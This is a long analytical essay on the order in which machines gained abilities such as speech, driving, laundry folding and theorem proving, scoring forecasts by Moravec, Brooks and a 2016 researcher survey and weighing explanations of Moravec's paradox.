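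In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence for work on a computer and thinks its gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". The remaining gaps are plausibly in judgement, since practice on checkable answers improves a model least where no program can check the answer. But some of what looks like poor judgement may be a lack of background knowledge. A new employee who had never talked to METR's researchers might also propose tests that the researchers found useless.

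### When long unaided work arrived

| | Demonstration | Parity | Dependable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that a program can check | 2024–25 for tasks of about an hour | 2026 for tasks of about a working day | About 2026, with people reviewing the results |
| Office work through a screen | 2024 | Not yet | Not yet without supervision |
| Whole projects for a paying client | 2025, for 2.5% of projects | Not yet; 15.8% by mid-2026 | Not yet |

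These dates apply only to tasks whose steps nobody had written down in advance. Spacecraft were already landing on the Moon in 1966 by following fixed sequences. The parity date for software is the most debatable because it is based on a 50% success rate on tasks with clear instructions, and an employee would have to finish more than half of the assigned work to keep a job.

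## How well the old forecasts got the order right

Machines gained these abilities in a different order at each of the three thresholds, so a forecast of what would come first can be right at one threshold and wrong at another. The table lists the abilities in order of first demonstration. It uses a broad version of each, such as continuous speech rather than single digits. A dash means machines had not crossed the threshold by December 2026.

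| Ability | Demonstration | Parity | Dependable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | 1992 | 2016–17 | 1997 for quiet dictation |
| Walking and running | 1996 | 2026, for speed only | About 2020, on four legs at inspection sites |
| Driving | 2007 | By 2025 | 2020, in part of one city |
| Handling household things | 2010 | — | — |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | Mid-2010s |
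| Typed conversation | 2020 | 2025 | About 2023 |
| Generality | 2020 | — | About 2023, for text |
| Written reasoning | 2022 | 2023–25 | About 2025, with checking |
| Joining sight and language | 2022 | — | About 2023, with checking |
| Joining sight, language and action | 2022 | — | — |
| General vision | 2022–23 | — | — |
| Social understanding | 2023 | 2023–24, in written stories | — |
| Office work through a screen | 2024 | — | — |
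| Long software tasks | 2024–25 | 2026 | About 2026, with review |
| Whole projects for a client | 2025 | — | — |

If each ability is dated by when it was demonstrated, the expectation of 2000 looks quite accurate. Hearing, walking, driving and handling objects came first, followed by language in 2020, integration in 2022 and long unaided work from 2024. The main exception is general vision, which arrived two or three years after a general language model. But this order leaves out narrow early versions, such as the theorem prover of 1956, the scripted conversation program of 1966 and the robot Shakey. Counting them would put reasoning, conversation and integration decades before walking.

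Machines matched people at two perception tasks, naming objects and transcribing telephone calls, by 2017, before anything else in the table. They reached parity on school examinations in 2023, typed conversation and driving by 2025, and long software tasks and running speed in 2026. They have not yet matched people at household handling or at general vision, which is also a perception task. Long unaided work is the one kind of integration that could still have come last, but in software it reached parity before household handling did.

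Ranking abilities by when they became dependable in use gives a similar order. Dictation came first, while handling objects and general vision were still not dependable by 2026. By then a company could give a machine a day's programming if someone reviewed the work, but household laundry was still beyond what machines could be relied on to do.

### Moravec's four generations

Moravec dated each generation of robot and said what it would add, so his timetable can be scored stage by stage.

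Moravec expected his first generation of robots, due by 2010, to get around, find and handle most objects, and follow fixed programs. Robots can now get around. He had predicted small home vacuum robots by 2005, and iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, began selling the Roomba in 2002, though early models mostly found their way by bumping into things. Robots still can't handle most objects. The best recent evidence of progress on handling comes from the American start-up Sunday, which put its Memo robot into twenty homes in autumn 2026. According to 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, Memo folded 1,860 garments over 121 sessions without extra training for each home, and worked without a remote operator 99.8% of the time. The 99.8% is the company's own figure, and it measures how seldom people took over, not how well the robot folded. It also covers only one chore, while Moravec's forecast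 was for most objects.

Moravec expected a second generation of robots by 2020 that would learn from success and failure. This happened on schedule in the laboratory, where OpenAI's cube-solving hand learned from numerical rewards in 2019. But Moravec meant a robot that would keep learning in its owner's kitchen, and today's robots mostly stop learning when they leave the company that trained them.

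The third generation of robots was due to add rehearsal in simulation by 2030. Engineers were already training legged robots that way in 2021, so the technique arrived early. But the engineers built the simulated floors, and no household robot makes its own simulation of the house it works in and practises there overnight.

Moravec expected the fourth generation of robots, due between 2030 and 2040, to reason. Programs reached gold-medal standard at the mathematics Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 a general model controlled a robot arm better than two specialised models did. Joining the reasoning program to the robot took little work, as he had expected. He also expected this generation to have human-level perception and movement, and that forecast runs until 2040.

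If we treat the four additions as separate events, we can compare them in six pairs. Learning and rehearsal arrived at about the same time, which leaves five pairs to judge. Moravec correctly predicted that learning and rehearsal would both come before reasoning. He got the other three pairs wrong because he expected handling most objects to come first, and it is the only one of the four that nobody has achieved.

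A defender of Moravec could argue that each generation was a whole robot that kept the abilities of the earlier ones. On that reading, nobody has built even the first generation, so the order of the later ones is untested. But his dates then look worse, because two generations are overdue. The first would be overdue even if the generations were spaced in proportion to evolution, since that would have put lizard-level robots in about 2019.

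### Brooks's four goals

Brooks gave no dates or order for his goals, so we can't test whether he got the order right. We can still check which of the goals machines have met.

| Goal | What machines can do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition of a two-year-old | Name kinds of thing without labelled examples, since about 2021 | Reliable counting, matching and judging of position |
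| Language of a four-year-old | Make sense of half-finished typed sentences, since about 2022 | Speech across a noisy room |
| Dexterity of a six-year-old | Fold towels and clothes, slowly | Shoelaces, and finding things by feel |
| Social understanding of an eight-year-old | Pass written stories about false beliefs, since 2023–24 | Noticing the same facts while watching people |

Machines have probably met the first goal, a two-year-old's ability to recognise objects, if that means recognising an unfamiliar kind of shoe. Current models can do this from a photograph. They score poorly on children's puzzles, but this is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because those puzzles test counting and matching more than naming. People who think a two-year-old's recognition includes knowing where the shoe is and how many there are will disagree that the goal has been met.

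Brooks's second goal is half met. It included understanding speech despite strange accents and noise, and speech recognisers still do badly with noise. A four-year-old can also tell who in the room is talking to her, which transcription tests don't measure.

Dexterity is the clearest failure, though there is some dispute about how far away success is. Brooks thinks robots need touch data that nobody is collecting in quantity. But a roboticist interviewed by Scientific American describes robots that judge force without it, using a camera to watch the rubber on their fingers bend, or a knife press into bread as they spread peanut butter. He says it works "way better than I expected". However, spreading peanut butter is much easier than tying a shoelace.

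The fourth goal is also at best half met. Machines have passed only the tests that use written stories, and nobody has shown that a machine can reliably track people's beliefs by watching a family. Brooks, who distrusted tests, would probably not accept any of these judgments.

### The survey of 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) provides a better test of forecasting because it has more forecasts from more people. Its survey went to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) responded in May and June 2016. The survey included 32 milestones, from winning at Angry Birds to writing a bestseller, and each respondent estimated when AI would reach four of them, chosen at random.

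Respondents estimated when each milestone would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the exact wording and results. Half the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others gave its chance of being feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two groups often disagreed. For example, the first group's median answer gave a two-legged robot a 50% chance of beating the fastest runners over 5 kilometres within ten years, while the second group's median was 30%.

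In early 2023 Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored the first group's answers with a Brier score, the average squared error of a set of probabilities:

B = average of (f − o)²

The error is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. For Python code, the median respondent had given a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten. Levermore rounded down to the nearest stated figure, so the forecast counted as 10%. He judged that the milestone had been met, so the error was (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. The laundry forecast counted as 50% and the milestone had not been met, so the error was 0.25.

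Levermore (2023) gave the researchers' forecasts for all 32 milestones a score of 0.21, where lower is better. Shifting every forecast later or sooner by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to about 0.27 and 0.29, respectively. Shuffling the forecasts at random among the milestones worsened it to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would move fastest. He counted ten milestones as met, while the forecasts implied about nine. Progress was faster than forecast in text and coding, and slower in robotics and games.

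These results are less impressive than they sound. A forecaster who had no idea about the order but knew that about ten of the 32 milestones would happen could have given each one a 31% chance and also scored 0.21. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts only once, and his shuffle scored worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27 with his rounding. The forecasts did contain some information about order, since four of the eight milestones with forecasts of at least 50% had happened, compared with six of the other 24.

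His rounding also made the researchers' forecasts look less accurate. He assigned 10% to six milestones that had happened, and these account for about 70% of the total error. But a forecast of 10% within three years and 50% within ten implies a probability above 10% after five and a half years.

### Ten milestones, in pairs

By December 2026, enough has happened to test the order directly. Concordance is the share of pairs of milestones that a forecast put in the right order. It does not depend on how far off the dates were, and calculating it requires no rounding of probabilities. The table uses ten of the milestones and the first group's median answers.

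| Milestone | Forecast, years from 2016 | When met |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3 | 2019 |
| Answer factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 5 | 2022 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop employee | 5.5 | Not yet |
| Write a school history essay that gets high grades | 7 | 2023 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 7 | 2023–24 |
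| Write simple algorithms in Python | 10 | 2021 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 10 | April 2026 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 10 | Not yet |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 35 | 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals | 50 | 2026 |

The dates for poker, factual questions, essays and Python come from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. Translation has no exact date because nobody has run that exact comparison, but any date between those for the essay and the Putnam contest gives the same count below. For the Putnam, DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best student got 90. The race date comes from the Beijing half-marathon. At the winning robot's average pace, 5 kilometres would take just under 12 minutes, while the fastest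 people need more than twelve and a half.

The laundry forecast is still unmet because robots fold too slowly. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a robot from the French start-up Gobano that folded white towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours with a 99.5% success rate, but at only 68% of a human worker's pace. Shirts are harder to fold than towels, and home robots can be much slower. *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that some still need several minutes for one garment and may fail on an unfamiliar type.

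The LEGO milestone is further off, though a few results look close. Robots at Carnegie Mellon University have built brick designs of more than 100 parts and worked alone for over half an hour. But the system creates the design and plans the assembly itself, so it doesn't have to follow printed instructions. The same laboratory also makes special gripper tools for bricks, while the milestone requires non-specialised hardware. Generalist AI's *The Robots Build Now, Too* describes a robot that copies a small structure after a person has built one in front of it.

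*BrickCraft-Duo* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested two real robot arms on five structures of up to nine steps, using only standard rectangular bricks. The arms finished each structure at least 60% of the time and completed at least 95% of the individual steps. If every brick had a 95% chance of going on correctly, a 100-brick set would come out right 0.6% of the time. The one-armed system in *BrickCraft* (2026) also did worse on longer builds.

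The test closest to the milestone is *JARVIS* (2026), in which nine AI models had to follow picture instructions with a simulated robot arm. They averaged 14.71 points out of 100, even with ready-made tools for the task and lenient scoring that counted a brick towards completion if it was within 5 centimetres of its place. Duplo is also difficult, despite its larger bricks. In *WorkBenchMark*, Ma, Swoboda and colleagues (2026) found that a system of separate perception and planning modules beat trained vision-language-action models at Duplo assembly, especially on long builds.

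Ten milestones make 45 pairs. Four pairs have equal forecasts (essay with translation, and the three pairs among Python, the race and LEGO), and laundry and LEGO are both unmet, so five pairs drop out. An unmet milestone counts as later than every met one. A pair is right if the milestone with the shorter forecast also came first, which gives

C = right pairs / (right pairs + wrong pairs) = 28 / (28 + 12) = 70%

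Guessing would give 50% on average. The twelve wrong pairs are as follows:

- The researchers expected laundry before essays, translation, Python, the race, the Putnam and theorems, and it came after all six.
- They expected Python after factual questions, essays and translation, and it came before all three.
- They expected LEGO before the Putnam and theorems.
- They expected the race before the Putnam.

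Nine of the twelve mistakes involve a robot. Among the seven milestones that need only a computer, the researchers ordered 17 of 20 pairs correctly. When they compared a computer task with a robot task, they got 11 of 19 right, hardly better than chance. Putting all seven computer tasks before all three robot tasks would have got 20 of 21 such pairs right (the total is higher because this ordering has no ties between the groups). The one mistake would have been putting theorems before the race, which came first by a few weeks.

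In 2016, many machine learning researchers still expected AI to master manual skills before abstract thought, much as people had in 2000. Moravec's paradox, which they presumably all knew, would have been a better guide to the order than the dates they forecast, though this is easier to see in 2026.

The researchers' dates were sometimes very accurate even where their order was wrong. AI reached the poker and essay milestones in the median forecast year and the race milestone about two months early. But it reached the Putnam milestone about 26 years early and the theorem one about 40 years early.

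### How much the 70% can bear

Ten milestones are few. About one random ordering in twelve would score 70% or better, so this result alone can't rule out luck.

The result also depends on the choice of milestones, and these ten mostly have fairly clear outcomes. They leave out Angry Birds, for example. The researchers expected machines to beat the best players within four years, and Alexander found in 2023 that this had not happened. If it still hasn't, adding the game lowers the concordance to 60%. But the survey's question was whether a leading lab could do it within a year, and that can be true for years without anyone doing it if no lab bothers with the game.

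Judges also disagree about whether the same milestone has been met. In February 2023 Levermore counted the school essay as unmet, while Alexander counted it as met that year. Both counted transcription in noise and varied accents as met, which is hard to reconcile with the speech tests of 2026. When Levermore changed his mind about two milestones, his Brier score rose from 0.19 to 0.21, according to the version of his post that cites Rethink Priorities.

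The last of the ten dates is the least certain. The full wording of the theorem milestone requires the machine to generate theorems as well as prove them, but most of the famous results of 2026 answered questions that people had asked. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) called a similar forecast ambiguous, because several people had told its author on social media that AI agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper. Counting the theorem milestone as unmet raises the concordance to 74%. The Python date is also debatable, because the milestone allows the system only a specification and some examples of sorted lists, while the models of 2021 had trained on a great deal of existing code. Moving Python after translation would raise the figure to 78%.

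The method of combining the answers shifts the result in the other direction. Grace and colleagues' paper averages the answers from both groups of respondents, which puts LEGO ahead of essays and removes the ties. With those medians, the concordance is 66%.

A deeper problem is that the milestones set very different standards. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that a threshold date is meaningful only if the target is well defined and the observations are comparable. In the survey, an AI essay only has to get a good grade, but a robot runner has to beat the fastest people alive, and a robot builder has to be able to assemble any LEGO set. If the laundry milestone had required only a demonstration, the Berkeley robot that spent 25 minutes on each towel would have met it in 2010, and the same forecasts would score 80%.

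## Why the order came out as it did

In 2016 machine learning researchers expected robots to fold laundry decades before computers proved important new theorems, but the theorems came first. The four main explanations offered for surprises like this one concern the evolution of the human brain, the growth of computing power, the supply of examples and feedback for machines to learn from, and researchers' habit of talking mostly about surprising tasks. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different conclusions about particular cases.

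### Evolution

Moravec's evolutionary argument was that natural selection has had far longer to improve sight and movement than abstract reasoning. Human sight is therefore much better designed than human arithmetic, and harder for engineers to match. If he was right, machines should take longest to match our oldest skills.

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, called this explanation important but inadequate, because basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. His own version starts from the size of the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, so storing the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes (750 at two bits per letter), more than a hundred thousand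 times too small. Our genes therefore can't contain a list of connection strengths, but they have room for a general plan of the brain, some instincts and a way of learning. On this view, evolution produced the network's design and its training method, and the connections take shape during each person's life.

Erdil estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, or between 10²³ and 10²⁵ by the age of thirty. The largest AI models train with at least as much computation, and on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Erdil concludes that if people are still better at a task, the brain must have a better method for it.

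He expects to find such methods where a skill is old and where being better at it helped our ancestors to survive and have children. Sight and control of the body meet both conditions. Advanced reasoning is too new. Communication is old, but being good at it gives an animal little advantage if the rest of its species is bad at it.

Erdil also draws a rule of thumb from the theory that can be applied without any biology. He expects machines to take over a task sooner if the best people are much better at it than typical people with the same amount of training. Long and strong selection for a skill leaves people nearly equal at it, whereas one mathematician can be ten times as productive as another. We tend to call a task hard if the best people are far ahead of everyone else, so we often get the real difficulty backwards. In December 2024 he expected the abstract parts of mathematics and science,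 software engineering, digital art and parts of senior management to be automated early, and the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons to be automated later.

The rule has exceptions, since nearly everyone can count to twenty and so can any simple computer. Erdil treats variation as only one signal among many. A commenter on his essay objected that athletes also vary hugely, because hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast however much they trained. Another replied that ordinary running is a fairer example. The best runners finish a marathon in about two hours, and an untrained 30-year-old could perhaps walk it in nine, or 4.5 times as long. But an ordinary chess player given 4.5 times as much thinking time would still lose to a champion. Finishing times and chess results are hard to compare, but people probably do differ less at running than at chess.

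### Computing power

Some people think that each ability arrives when machines become fast enough to train and run large enough networks. Moravec held this view alongside the evolutionary one, writing in his 1976 essay *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* that "with enough power, anything will fly." He rated the optic nerve at about ten billion edge-detecting operations a second and found the computers at Stanford more than a million times too slow. *Reflections on 2025*, a defence of the idea by Albanie, a former computer vision researcher who now evaluates AI models, starts from Moravec's essay.

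This would explain why reasoning programs came before machine sight, because a little logic needs far less arithmetic than a camera image does. It also explains why progress was slow for so long. According to Moravec, individual researchers had computers that ran only about a million instructions a second from about 1960 to 1990. Their machines then became hundreds of times faster, and methods that had seemed hopeless started to work. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton generalised the point, arguing that methods which use more computation keep beating methods that rely on human knowledge. In early 2021, a simple system trained with far more computation beat the specialised vision networks that Albanie had spent months designing at Oxford.

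Better methods also contributed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that by 2019 the best network needed only about 1/44 as much computation as the 2012 ImageNet winner to match its accuracy. Anyone forecasting from computing power therefore has to forecast improvements in methods as well.

The explanation also needs an estimate of how much computing power each ability requires. Moravec could make one for sight because biologists had studied the retina in detail. Nobody had a comparable estimate for folding a shirt or proving a new theorem, so nobody could predict when computers would be fast enough to do either.

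Robots are a good test of the computing-power explanation. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the largest models for handling objects typically trained with about 1% of the computation that the leading models in other fields used. This gap is weak support for the explanation, because many of the robot models came from laboratories that were also building the much larger models and could have used more computation. Epoch AI thinks these laboratories had too little robot data to make good use of it, and that hardware may also have held them back.

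According to Epoch AI, DeepMind's RT-2 took about 5.7 × 10²³ operations to train, including the training of the vision and language networks inside it, while GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ and was far more general. This comparison is rough, because most of RT-2's computation went into pictures and text. By mid-2025 the largest amount that Epoch AI could find for robot training alone was about 10²³, a third of GPT-3's total. Still, more computing power would not supply the recordings that a robot model needs to train on.

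### Data and feedback

Examples and feedback are much easier to get for some abilities than for others. A model can learn language by predicting the next word in existing text, which already contains the right answer. A computer can check mathematics and code, and a simulator can score walking. Handling objects has none of these advantages. If the ease of getting examples and feedback determines the order, language should come early, and mathematics and walking should come well before laundry.

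Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) treats the paradox as a problem of scarce data. People write down what others have to learn. Nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone knows how to do it and nobody could put it into words. The web therefore has much more about the skills we have to learn than about those evolution gave us, so the evolutionary and data explanations often make the same predictions.

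The company tested its robots on chores that the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed as a "Robot Olympics", such as turning a sock inside out, using a key and washing a greasy pan. After further training on each chore, mostly with less than nine hours of recordings, its general robot model succeeded 52% of the time on average. The company also gave extra training to an ordinary vision-language model with no earlier training on robot data. That model never succeeded, and got only 9% of the way through the tasks on average, compared with 72% for the robot model. General knowledge was clearly not enough, but more data wouldn't have solved everything. The hardest laundry task required the robot to put its gripper inside a sleeve, and the gripper was too wide.

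The kind of data matters as well as the amount. In IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, Hao-Shu Fang, who built a large collection of robot recordings, argues that vision alone can't show the physical dynamics a robot has to master. So his recordings let a model learn when contact happens and how it develops. Brooks makes a similar complaint about touch.

But Apple's experiment doesn't fit a simple version of this explanation, because a general model with no special training on robot arms beat two models that had it, and did much better than an older version of itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that the part of a robot model that interprets pictures and instructions is usually good enough already, so better general models don't usually lead directly to better robots. Both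 could be right, since Apple's tasks rewarded planning and none involved cloth.

Moravec has moved some way towards the data explanation. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026) reports that he still considers AI broadly on the course he predicted, but admits one important mistake. He had expected advanced AI to consist of separate modules whose abilities people had programmed, but neural networks developed their abilities from data. He was also surprised by how soon they could pass the Turing test. His admission leaves open whether the success of models without bodies refutes the idea that human-level intelligence needs a body, a harder question that Gwern (2026) included in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list drawn up for an interviewer.

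### Attention

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks there may be much less to explain. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, he argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox and that it mostly reflects which problems researchers find interesting.

A proper test would take a sample of tasks and compare how hard each one is for people and for machines. Suppose there are 100 tasks, divided equally among four groups:

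- Easy for both, such as measuring how bright a picture is.
- Hard for both, such as predicting hit songs.
- Easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing football.
- Hard for people and easy for machines, such as searching the whole web.

Across all 100 tasks, a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for machines. But researchers rarely discuss the tasks that are easy for both, which are boring, or those that are hard for both, which are hopeless. If they consider only the other 50, everything hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa. The forum post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* makes the same argument, and attributes the mistaken impression of an inverse relationship to people remembering surprising cases better than expected ones.

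A commenter on that post added that difficulty has many separate scales, and that human ability covers only a short range of each. Within one scale, the same tasks are often harder for both people and machines. GPT-3 got fewer four-digit additions right than two-digit ones, as people do, and shirts are harder than towels for robots to handle. As technology improves, machines move along each scale at a different speed. At any given time they have usually either passed the human range or not reached it, so comparisons between scales look paradoxical.

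Narayanan also argues that a task's difficulty depends on whether its domain is closed or open. In a closed domain such as chess, the rules specify everything. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked in closed domains and broke down outside them, because reasoning in open domains such as law and medicine requires common sense. Narayanan suggests that a lack of verifiers may be part of the problem, since no program can give immediate and accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. On this point he largely agrees with the data-and-feedback explanation.

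Some readers of AI as Normal Technology thought Narayanan had missed the point. One said that nobody ever meant the paradox to cover every task. Another said that 32 bytes can describe a chessboard, at four bits for each of its 64 squares, while exabytes could not fully describe a flower. The comparison supports Narayanan's distinction between closed and open domains, but it also gives a good reason to expect physical tasks to be harder, whichever tasks researchers choose to discuss.

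The argument about attention explains why the paradox seems more general than it is, but not why machines proved theorems before they could do laundry, since researchers were paying attention to both. Narayanan's conclusion that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth looked wrong within months, when models began proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. His distinction is better supported, because a computer can check a proof but not a legal argument.

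### Five cases

The table compares each explanation with five cases. For the attention explanation, the comparison uses the difference between closed and open domains, because the point about surprising tasks can't be used to predict the result on any single task.

| Case | Evolution | Computing power | Data and feedback | Attention (closed or open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012 | Fails: sight is ancient but came early | Succeeds: graphics cards made the training practical | Succeeds: 1.2 million labelled photographs | Succeeds: good on a fixed kind of photograph, much worse on odd ones |
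| Running, 2026 | Fails: legs are older than skilled hands | Predicts nothing: the record also needed better motors | Succeeds: simulators supply practice and scores | Succeeds: a cleared course is nearly closed |
| Laundry | Succeeds: still unsolved | Fails: laboratories had power to spare | Succeeds: few recordings, poor simulation | Succeeds: homes are open |
| Research mathematics | Succeeds: a new skill at which people vary greatly | Predicts nothing: no estimate of the power needed | Succeeds: computers can check the answers | Succeeds, if proof counts as closed |
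| Elementary visual questions | Succeeds: easy for people, still hard for machines | Fails: the largest models still make mistakes | Fails in its simple form: pictures are plentiful | Fails: models miscount even simple drawings |

By this count, the explanation based on data and feedback fits four cases, as does the closed-or-open distinction, while evolution fits three and computing power one. These totals make the first two look better than they are, because people mostly worked out these explanations after they knew the results, though Erdil put mathematics and software on his list in 2024, before the strongest results in either.

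Image recognition in 2012 is a difficult case for the evolutionary explanation, because computer vision matched humans on a test years before language did. A defender can reply that eyes did not evolve to tell dog breeds apart, and that general vision still lags. Narayanan points out that people used to cite computer vision as an example of Moravec's paradox and stopped after the breakthrough. He adds that the main ideas of deep learning already existed in the 1980s, but the breakthrough came only when researchers started using graphics cards. This is the computing-power explanation, and image recognition is its most convincing case.

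The evolutionary explanation fits running less well. Animals were walking hundreds of millions of years before primates had skilled hands, so if older skills were harder to automate, robots should have mastered housework before walking. People have run on two legs for only a few million years, but walking on four legs is ancient, and simulated four-legged robots could learn it in minutes by 2021.

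The best reply is that speed records depend on motors as much as control, as cars showed long ago. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robots are really advancing because they're learning to think for themselves*, reports that robotics executives consider backflips and parkour misleading signs of progress. On this view, the ancient skill is moving safely through a cluttered world, which robots still do badly. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the evolutionary explanation hard to refute, because whenever machines acquire a skill, a defender can say that the truly ancient skill was something else.

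Erdil's argument about the genome suggests a better explanation of running. A foal walks within hours of birth, so its genes must supply most of what it needs to walk. This fits the argument because a program for walking can be small. The networks that control simulated legs often have fewer than a million weights, which would fit easily into a genome. If so, the age of a skill may matter less than how much a brain has to learn to perform it, and using hands and eyes probably takes far more learning than using legs.

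The amount of training data alone doesn't easily explain the trouble with elementary vision. Models have trained on billions of pictures, yet they still miscount the mugs on a table. Physical Intelligence blames the captions and labels that came with the pictures, which may explain some of the lost detail. But Zhan and colleagues raised scores by enlarging the pictures, without any retraining. Their result also weakens the evolutionary explanation, because it suggests that some of the trouble came from how engineers fed pictures to the models rather than from anything special about human vision.

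Vision's smaller share of computing power may not fully explain why it lagged behind language. Epoch AI found that the largest vision and language models were trained with similar amounts of computation until 2020, after which language models used far more and standalone vision models never caught up. But today's largest models process both images and text, and on Google's exam of easy questions, extra reasoning, which also uses more computation, helped much less with visual errors than with errors about text.

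The distinction between closed and open tasks fails here. A strip of drawn objects is about as closed as a chessboard, and the simple classifier that Zhan and colleagues trained to count the objects did so perfectly, while the general model failed on crowded strips. Being closed makes a task easy for a program built or trained for it, but not necessarily for a general model.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

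Running a large organisation is a useful test because the explanations make different predictions about it. Management is a new skill by evolutionary standards, and the best managers seem to be far better than typical ones, so Erdil's rule implies that AI should learn it early. The data and attention explanations imply that AI should learn it late, because results take years to appear, nobody can replay a decision to compare alternatives, and the work is open-ended. Erdil himself expected data to be especially scarce in management, and predicted that AI would make managers much more productive without replacing them. So far, models have done much worse at work that people have to judge than at work that a program can check, which favours the data and attention explanations. If an AI manages a large company well while robots still struggle to handle shirts, the evolutionary explanation will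 look much stronger.

For hands, the evolutionary and data explanations differ on how much experience a machine needs. A child who is awake for 13 hours a day has had about 28,000 waking hours by the age of six, when many children can tie their shoelaces. Generalist AI announced in November 2025 that it had trained a robot model on 270,000 hours of recorded handling, almost ten times as much. No robot has a six-year-old's dexterity, which fits Erdil's view that the brain has a better way of learning. But a child also feels what she touches and learns from her own mistakes, and recordings capture this poorly. If robots become dexterous soon after companies collect touch data on a similar scale, scarce data was the main obstacle. Erdil is probably right if robots still fumble with laces after getting far more of this kind of experience than any person has.

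The role of computing power would be easier to test. A company could train larger and larger networks on one fixed set of robot recordings. If the networks kept getting much better at laundry, computing power would matter more than Epoch AI's analysis suggests. Epoch AI expects that robot models could improve quickly if data and hardware stop being obstacles, because so much unused computing power is available.

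The feedback explanation is also easy to test on visual questions. Software that draws a scene can record how many objects it has drawn, so it can produce unlimited pictures with correct answers, much like the checkable problems that improved models' mathematics. If practice on these drawings also taught models to count mugs in photographs, the problem was a lack of good feedback. If models got better only at the drawings, that explanation would be less convincing, and Erdil's claim that the brain learns to see by a better method would be more plausible.

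Testing Narayanan's claim requires a fair sample of tasks. Researchers could draw several hundred at random from an official list of what people do at work, including the dull ones, and measure how hard each is for people and for machines. They would have to choose the tasks before finding out what machines could do. If the tasks easiest for people were still the hardest for machines, Moravec's paradox would reflect more than which tasks researchers pay attention to. If the two kinds of difficulty were almost unrelated, that would support Narayanan, though it would not explain why machines could prove theorems before they could fold shirts.

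## What the record says about forecasting methods

An explanation that fits the past may still be useless for forecasting. To forecast when machines would gain an ability, people have mostly added up the time its parts would need, compared computers with brains, surveyed experts, extended measured trends, or asked what a machine could learn from. These methods have given dates for human-level AI from about 2030 to 2392. Nobody can check those dates yet, but some forecasts of single abilities made with the same methods can now be checked.

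### Adding up the parts

One way to forecast general AI is to treat the mind as a set of modules, estimate how long researchers will need for each, and expect a general machine when all of them are built. Robin Hanson, the economist who had argued with Moravec, tried a version of this in 2012. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, and that summer he went back to a conference on probability in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the field had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. A few veterans at the conference roughly agreed. He kept asking specialists in other fields the same question until 2017, using each field's definition from twenty years earlier so that nobody could choose one that favoured whatever had gone well.

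If a field has covered a fraction f of the distance in twenty years and keeps its pace, it needs another

20/f − 20

years. At 5%, that is 380 years. Hanson concluded that AI probably had at least a century to go. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the sum to all his answers, and the median field reached human level in 2392.

| Field, and year of the answer | Covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace | By December 2026 |
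|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning, 2012 | 5% | 380 | Language models match people on some tests |
| Natural language, 2013 | 20% | 80 | Parity in five-minute typed chats, in 2025 |
| Robotic grasping, 2014 | Under 1% | More than 1,980 | No parity in housework |

Hanson's calculation assumes, without saying so, that researchers build the parts separately and that the last part cannot arrive as a by-product of work on another. If both held, the date would depend on the slowest field, and grasping alone would take until about the year 4000. AI Impacts avoided this by using the median field, and warned that a few fast fields might be enough for general AI, or that an important field might not exist yet.

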